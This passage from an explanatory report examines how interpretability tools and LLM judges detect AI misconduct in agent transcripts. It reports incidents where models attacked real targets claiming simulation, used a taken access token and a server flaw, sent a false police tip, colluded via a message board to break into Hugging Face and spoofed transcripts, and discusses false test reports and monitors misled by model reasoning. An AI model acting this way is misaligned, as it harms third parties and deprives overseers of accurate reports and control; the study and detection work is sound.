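Anthropic's first report concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, which is what their written reasoning indicated. The September report withdraws at least the strong form of that conclusion and focuses on Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository.

The researchers applied NLAs and a second tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. When Mythos 5's reasoning described its environment as simulated, activations resembling those for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of token positions, against 8.2% in a matched control. The NLA results were similarly modest:

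| Material examined | What the explanations suggested | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 234 actions for which Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a simulation | The environment was real | 44 (19%) |
| 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless | Rationalisation | 103 (4%) |
| 210 answers in which another model ruled out attacking real targets, then continued | Rationalisation | 10 (5%) |

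For the two rows on rationalisation, the researchers required the signal to appear on at least ten tokens in at least three of five separate runs of the NLA, to guard against counting a single invented remark. For the other model, an unreleased research system, they also examined answers in which it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. They found no reliable signal in those answers, which makes the model's 5% figure more convincing.

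The 19% is harder to interpret because Anthropic gives no matched control for it. Mythos 5 was on the internet, and its context was full of genuine websites and certificates, so an explanation that mentions a "real" payment page could reflect what the model had just read rather than a belief at odds with its reasoning. Anthropic points out a similar difficulty with the rationalisation results. The model was arguing that its environment was simulated, so "building a justification" may just describe the text. Anthropic calls the findings inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive.

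The stronger evidence came from experiments that didn't use activations. Anthropic showed each tool output on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had treated only 1% of them as signs of the real internet. The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. Adding realistic details made the model more likely to mention that the target might be real, but didn't stop it from acting. When the transcript included one line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

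These checks support the conclusion that Mythos 5 reasoned badly about the evidence. It is still unclear whether the model also believed that the internet was real but did not write this down. Anthropic currently trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

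The assessment also shows that a model's reasoning can mislead an LLM judge. One of Anthropic's monitors, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half. A team could run its judge with and without the reasoning on a sample and read the traces where the verdicts differ. To check for false test reports, the judge would compare the final message with the tool record before seeing the model's explanation.

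Anthropic also ran its cyber classifiers over the models' actions, and each flagged more than 40% of the turns in all three transcripts. But many of those turns came before the model reached the public internet. The classifiers recognise hacking, which was the assigned task. They would have stopped the incidents, but in a log of cybersecurity exercises they wouldn't pick out the ones in which the model reached the public internet.

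### Counting the behaviour in training

Anthropic searched its training transcripts for milder cases of this reasoning to find its origin, such as a model arguing that a forbidden shortcut technically followed the rules. LLM classifiers found such cases in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. The rate didn't rise with training, so the training probably wasn't consistently rewarding this reasoning. Other recent models had similar rates but behaved better in later tests, so the mild cases may have little to do with the severe one.

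A narrower search used only text to find and scope reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused because its environment was simulated. Anthropic stratified the sample by families of related tasks instead of score bands, and estimated that these acts occurred in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. They were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface. Some of those tasks had no available solution because of faults in the environment, and this finding led Anthropic to fix or remove many of them.

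In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* extended the review beyond cybersecurity. In one case, a model used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. In another, Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's website during an internal session and used it to query a paid database. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* also describes a false tip about a homicide that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia's police on 18 July, during an exercise on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September.

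The company found these cases by reviewing transcripts and is still looking, so they can't yet be used to calculate a rate. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's automatic detection and blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in testing. That test is necessary, but a tool that passes it could still miss a kind of case that nobody has found. For example, the instructions in the case of the tip ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms, so a search for broken instructions might have missed it.

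### An investigation from messages alone

METR's investigation of a different incident shows how much outsiders can learn without activations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the investigation, published as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

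The investigators' main evidence was a message board the agents had improvised on a shared server. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that they reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. From these they established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had to write to one another to coordinate, so the evidence was already in words. An index with one row per trace would have made the connections harder to see, because no single agent's transcript contains the whole exchange.

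This method relies on the record being genuine, but according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Activations recomputed from falsified text would be no more reliable than the text itself. Only activations saved while the agents were running would be independent of the altered text, provided the agents couldn't tamper with those too.

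## What concept features miss or misread

If a team searches ten million genuine traces for false test reports and gets no hits, the assistant may never have made one. But the search will also return nothing if the SAE has no feature for the concept, if the feature is inactive on the real cases, or if a bad label led the team to leave the feature out of the query.

### Concepts without a feature of their own

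An SAE has a fixed number of features, and training uses them for patterns that recur in the training text. Goodfire's SAE for Llama was trained on short chatbot conversations, so it may have no feature for something that happens mainly in long agent runs, such as the model reporting a test it never ran.

Developers can also deliberately remove features, which may be why Jiang and colleagues found about 4,000 of that SAE's features unlabelled. A search by label can't find an unlabelled feature. But if the index still records the feature's strength, comparing two sets of traces could rank it highly, and the team could then label it. If a team suspects the feature itself is gone, it needs a different SAE or a probe.

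A concept may also be split over several features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies features that respond to a word's first letter, because the right answer is known for every word. One SAE had two features for "L", one for capitals and one for lower case. An SAE might also have separate features for unit tests, browser tests and test files. A team that searches with only one of them will undercount, but can fix this fairly easily by adding the others. To detect a split, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on, and look for a jump in accuracy.

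Absorption is harder to notice. One feature in an SAE for Google's small Gemma-2-2B model was active on most words beginning with "S", so anyone reading its top examples would have labelled it "starts with S". But it was inactive on "short", because a separate feature for that word had absorbed the information about the first letter.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose an activation contains "starts with S" and "short", each with strength 1 and in perpendicular directions. With two separate features, the penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single feature pointing midway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation with strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The SAE can therefore lower its penalty by turning "starts with S" off whenever "short" is on. Chanin and colleagues got the same result in a toy SAE with four known concepts. It learned all four correctly when they occurred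 independently, but when one concept occurred only together with another, the feature for the broader concept became inactive wherever the narrower one was present.

The information that "short" starts with S was still in the activation, but not in the feature that a person would have looked up. When the researchers removed the first-letter component from the "short" feature, that feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling answer.

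"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in SAEs with more features or fewer active at a time. None of the features matched a linear probe at recognising first letters. The rates may differ for a concept like dishonesty, but false test reports have the structure that leads to absorption, because every claim that tests have passed is also a claim about a finished action. If an SAE has learned a feature for "all tests passed", its "finished action" feature could be inactive on the messages the team wants to find.

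Searchers can partly remedy absorption by using narrow features as well as broad ones and counting a trace if any of them is active, but this produces more false hits. Changing how many features may be active at once doesn't solve the problem. In the first-letter tests, SAEs with more active features tended to have higher recall but lower precision. Jiang and colleagues name absorption as a limit of their method and suggest combining several SAEs or training one on the kind of text under study.

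### Features that stay silent on matching text

A feature with a sensible label may respond to only some of the text that fits the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts on which it was active and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them. For a feature active on mentions of watermelon, for instance, the new texts would also mention watermelon. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it is active.

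The instructions leave out labels because, with a label, a low score could mean either that the feature is unreliable or that the label is wrong.

In an SAE with about a million features, most of the features tested did well on sensitivity. Of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower. Tian and colleagues write that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity", which seems a little strong for 6%. But a team that chooses a feature by its label can't tell whether it is one of the 82.

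The new texts were evidently good enough imitations of the originals, so their quality is unlikely to explain why features stayed inactive on them. People rated 62 of the texts on which a feature had stayed inactive, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real excerpts on which the feature had been active.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. Larger SAEs can have more specific features, which could help find a particular kind of misconduct, but their average feature is less reliable.

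These averages probably make the features a safety team would use look better than they are. Tian and colleagues tested only features that were active at least 15 times in two million tokens and that usually stayed active when the text was cut to about 20 tokens. Those conditions excluded 79% of the sampled features in the million-feature SAE. They would probably also exclude a feature for a rare behaviour, or one that depends on an earlier tool call.

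Sensitivity also differs from recall for a behaviour, because it is measured on imitations of text that the feature already responds to. If a feature is active only on false reports in English, the imitations will be in English too. The feature could have a sensitivity of 0.95 and still miss every false report in Portuguese.

A team can run this test on the few features its search depends on. It should use more than ten imitations per feature, because a feature that is active on nine out of ten could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

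### Wrong, broad and narrow labels

A label that is too narrow can hide a useful feature. When Jiang and colleagues compared ordinary chat responses with versions rewritten in an imaginative tone, the feature whose frequency differed most had a label about groups gathering to share stories in atmospheric or mysterious settings. A language model rated the label as unrelated to "imaginative". Anyone searching the labels for imaginative writing would probably have skipped this feature.

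Labels that are too broad cause the opposite mistake, because the team believes that a search covers more than it does. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of automatic labels, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report that language models often write overly broad or generic labels, and that the result depends heavily on the instructions and the model. Tian and colleagues also ran into this in early trials, when they gave the text-writing model a feature's automatic label along with the excerpts and the new texts became *less* likely to activate the feature.

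To test a label, researchers can give it to a second language model, have that model predict the feature's strength on each token of a new text, and compare the predictions with the real strengths. Feldhus and Kopf cite an early study that tested labels for the individual units of GPT-2 XL this way. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Labels for SAE features should score higher, because single units mix several concepts, but the result shows that a fluent label can be of little help in predicting a feature's strength.

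In an easier test, a judge sees only the feature's label and picks which texts in a mixed set should activate the feature. The test's usefulness depends on the choice of inactive texts. Suppose a feature labelled "software testing" activates only on reports of *failed* tests. If the inactive texts are recipes and football reports, the label will pass easily. If they include reports of successful tests, the judge will pick those too, showing that the label is too broad.

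If a feature responds to several unrelated things, relabelling it from the team's own log won't help, because no short label would be right. Reading the matches would show that they are unrelated, and can also reveal what several accurate labels have in common. In a sample of the Pile, Jiang and colleagues found that features for questions and answers often occurred together with features for software. The labels didn't mention that the texts were discussions in the style of StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

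Even an accurate label usually describes only when a feature is active. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such a label doesn't describe what would change in the model's output if the feature were turned off. They use the weights to compute which next words each feature makes more likely. One feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". On average, only about a quarter of the features in each layer of two Gemma models promoted such a coherent group of words, so most can't be labelled this way.

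### Talk of deception and deception itself

Suppose an index built with a reader model has a feature labelled "deception", and the team hopes to use it to find false test reports. It might be active on these invented texts as follows:

| Text | Author | Feature strength | Did the author deceive anyone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "She told him no letter had come, and pushed the ashes deeper into the grate." | Assistant, writing a novel at the user's request | 0.9 | No |
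| "You lied to me. You never ran those tests." | User | 0.8 | No |
| "I'm sorry, I misled you about the tests." | Assistant, after the accusation | 0.8 | Perhaps, earlier |
| "I ran the tests and they passed." | Assistant, with no test command in the trace | 0 | Perhaps |

The feature matches its label in the first three rows, because those texts are about deception. The false report is about tests, and a successful lie usually contains no mention of deception, so little in the text may lead the reader model to represent deception there.

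This makes the search ineffective in a large log. Suppose ten million traces include 200,000 stories with a deceitful character, 10,000 accusations and 8,000 false test reports, all in separate traces. If the feature is active in 90% of the stories and accusations but only 5% of the false reports, the search returns 180,000 stories, 9,000 accusations and 400 false reports. Its precision is about 0.2% and its recall is 5%.

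Searching only the assistant's words removes the accusations, and searching only the coding product's logs removes most of the stories. Neither step finds more of the 8,000 cases. The team might do better to keep the accusations as leads and check the assistant's previous message against the tool record. The apology is weaker evidence than it looks, because an assistant may apologise for something it didn't do.

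A deception feature in the deployed model might pick up more of the false reports. The team would need to compare false reports with honest ones that have the same wording, just as the concealment features in Claude Mythos Preview needed a comparison.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) tested the same distinction for reasoning. Earlier studies had compared models' step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text and called the features that differed most "reasoning features". Ma and colleagues suspected that many of these features respond only to words typical of reasoning, such as "wait" and "therefore".

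They give a simplified mathematical argument for why an SAE might prefer such words. Suppose reasoning adds to an activation both a cue that is the same every time and a pattern that varies with the wording and content, spread over k directions. Under the classic sparsity penalty, and with perpendicular features, the best strength for each feature is its score minus λ/2, or zero if the score is below λ/2.

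For example, a cue might have size 1 and the varying part an average squared size of 1, with k = 100 and λ = 0.4. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8. The varying part has a typical score of 0.1 in each direction, so about 95% of its scores fall below the threshold of 0.2 and disappear. Measured by squared size, the SAE retains 64% of the cue and about 1% of the varying part, although both started equally large. Ma and colleagues present this as a motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

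The experiments tested the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Each test inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate a feature into ordinary text, for example three single words at random positions. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became measurably more active, though some of these effects were small. In the main results, the effect was large, at least 0.8 standard deviations, for 23% to 66% of the features.

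A harder test covered 248 of the remaining features. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what triggered each feature, then wrote text that contained the guessed trigger but no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to remove the trigger. A text without reasoning counted against a feature if it activated the feature at more than half the maximum strength seen on the original reasoning examples. A paraphrase counted against it if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds for each feature, and none of the 248 passed. Some responded to openings like "Let's break down", and others to the formal style of "We are given".

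This test is very demanding, because a model that gets ten attempts to make a feature give the wrong result will probably succeed with most features, including some that would work fairly well on ordinary text. The experiments also used passages of only 64 tokens and judged each feature alone, and the researchers acknowledge that several features together might still track reasoning. But the result does undermine the common shortcut of assuming that a feature detects a behaviour because it separates examples of that behaviour from ordinary text. The feature may be responding only to the vocabulary that usually goes with the behaviour.

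Some features do respond to conduct, such as the one Jiang and colleagues used to find text stuck in a loop. Repetition is visible in the text itself, whereas a false test report is false because of something missing earlier in the trace. A feature search will probably work much better for conduct that is visible in the text, such as flattery, rambling or a switch of language.

Longer units of text may also help, but only partly. Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 features from their SAE for reconstructing chunk averages and found that 34.8% tracked a stable concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% for a token-by-token SAE.

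### Changes between model versions

Weekly hit counts are comparable only if the same text would produce the same result in any week. If the index is built from the deployed model's activations, updating the model can change that result.

Suppose the team keeps its old SAE after the update. On ordinary turns, a feature's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the team has set the cutoff 4 above the average, so about 32 turns per million pass by chance. If the new version raises the average by 0.3 without changing the assistant's behaviour, about 108 per million will pass, more than tripling the false alarms.

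If the team trains a new SAE for the new version, the old "software testing" feature may split into three, or a narrower feature may absorb part of it. If the team also moves from 65,000 features to a million, the sensitivity figures from Tian and colleagues suggest that an average feature would respond to 7% or 8% fewer matching texts, which would lower the count even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

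To measure such a shift, the team can run both versions, each with its own SAE, over the same few thousand old traces. Because the text is identical, any difference in hits comes from the versions and their SAEs. The team can then adjust the new cutoff until it flags the same share of known honest traces as the old one. Matching the false alarm rates doesn't ensure that the new feature finds the same real cases, so the team also needs to test it separately on known false reports.

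A fixed reader model avoids these problems, but the text it reads still changes. If a new version of the coding assistant stops writing "all tests passed" and instead puts a row of green ticks in a table, the feature may respond to fewer reports even though just as many are false. The team therefore has to measure recall separately for each version of the assistant, as it would with an LLM judge.

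### When a search finds nothing

Each of these failures can make a search miss real cases without warning. A search that returns no hits is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is absent, and how weak depends on what the team knows about the search's recall.

A search's misses tend to share a cause. Suppose the search has a recall of 40% and the log contains ten false reports. If all ten are in a language or format that the feature never responds to, the search will always miss them all. If the misses were independent, the chance of finding none would be only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, so an empty result would nearly rule out ten cases.

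In an honest summary of an empty search, the team would state which kinds of case they tested, how many of those cases the search found, and which kinds they didn't test, rather than writing only "We found no evidence of false reports."

### A routine for checking a search

To find out what a search can detect, the team can plant known cases in a copy of the log and see how many come back. Each false report should have an honest twin, with the same final message but a successful test run earlier in the trace. A language model can then paraphrase the false reports, keeping the false claim but changing the words, the format and the language. Invented results might look like this:

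| Planted traces | Number | Found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False reports in the usual wording | 20 | 20 |
| Honest twins | 20 | 17 |
| False reports, paraphrased in English | 20 | 12 |
| False reports, paraphrased in Portuguese | 20 | 5 |

The first row is consistent with a recall of at least 86% for cases of that sort. But the search also flagged 17 of the 20 honest twins, so it is detecting reports of successful tests, whether or not they are true. It also depends partly on wording, and its recall in Portuguese could be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The team therefore needs to check the tool record and needs Portuguese examples.

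Planted cases can reveal a weakness, but they can't establish recall on the real log, because real cases may take forms that nobody thought to plant. Somebody should also read the paraphrases, since a careless one may turn a false report into an honest "I haven't run the tests yet". If the index uses the deployed model's activations, running the model over a false report that somebody else wrote may not produce the internal state the model has when it misreports unprompted. It is better to plant false reports that the model itself made, on tasks set up to elicit them.

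The next check is to search the same log with a second SAE or a probe. Suppose the first search finds 120 confirmed false reports and a probe finds 100, of which the first search had already found 80. This suggests that the first search has a recall of 80% and that the log contains 120 / 0.8 = 150 cases. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

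The estimate assumes that a case missed by one method is no more likely to be missed by the other. If both methods depend on English wording, the log could contain another 200 false reports in Portuguese without changing the estimate. A probe trained on the first search's hits will miss many of the same cases. Two SAEs trained on the same model may also have similar gaps, because absorption is common. The cases found by only one method are often the most useful result. Chanin and colleagues discovered the problem with "short" by looking at words that a probe classified correctly and the feature missed.

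Reading random unflagged traces is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on someone's idea of what a case looks like. It can reveal an unexpected form of the behaviour and, as in the earlier prevalence estimates, put an upper limit on how many cases remain, though it can't rule out a few dozen in ten million traces. Whoever reads the traces has to check the tool record as well as the final message.

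The last check, which requires the deployed model, is to change the feature and see whether the model behaves differently. For traces that ended in a false report, the team can restart the model just before the final message and set the feature's strength to zero while it writes that message. If false reports fall from 60% of responses to 20%, and turning off an unrelated feature of similar strength leaves them near 60%, the feature was helping to produce the behaviour in those traces.

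Liu and Deng ran a simpler version of this experiment on single next words. They turned off 100 features in each of several layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, choosing features whose weights pointed to a coherent group of words. Depending on the layer, the model's score for the feature's top word changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1. Turning off comparison features of matched size changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. (A change of 1 multiplies a word's odds by about 2.7 if the other scores stay the same.) These results are good evidence that the features affect the words they point to, but a false report depends on much more than one word.

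Strengthening a feature is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues added three of their supposed reasoning features to a Gemma model's activations at twice their maximum strength. They report minimal changes or degradations, but one feature cut accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the change probably disrupted the model's ability to answer at all. A team that strengthened a "false report" feature this much might also see behaviour change for reasons unrelated to honesty.

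A feature may still be a good detector if turning it off has no effect. It could track the false report without helping to cause it, or other features could carry the same information. A positive result covers only the traces in which the feature was active, so the team can't use it to draw conclusions about false reports that the search missed.
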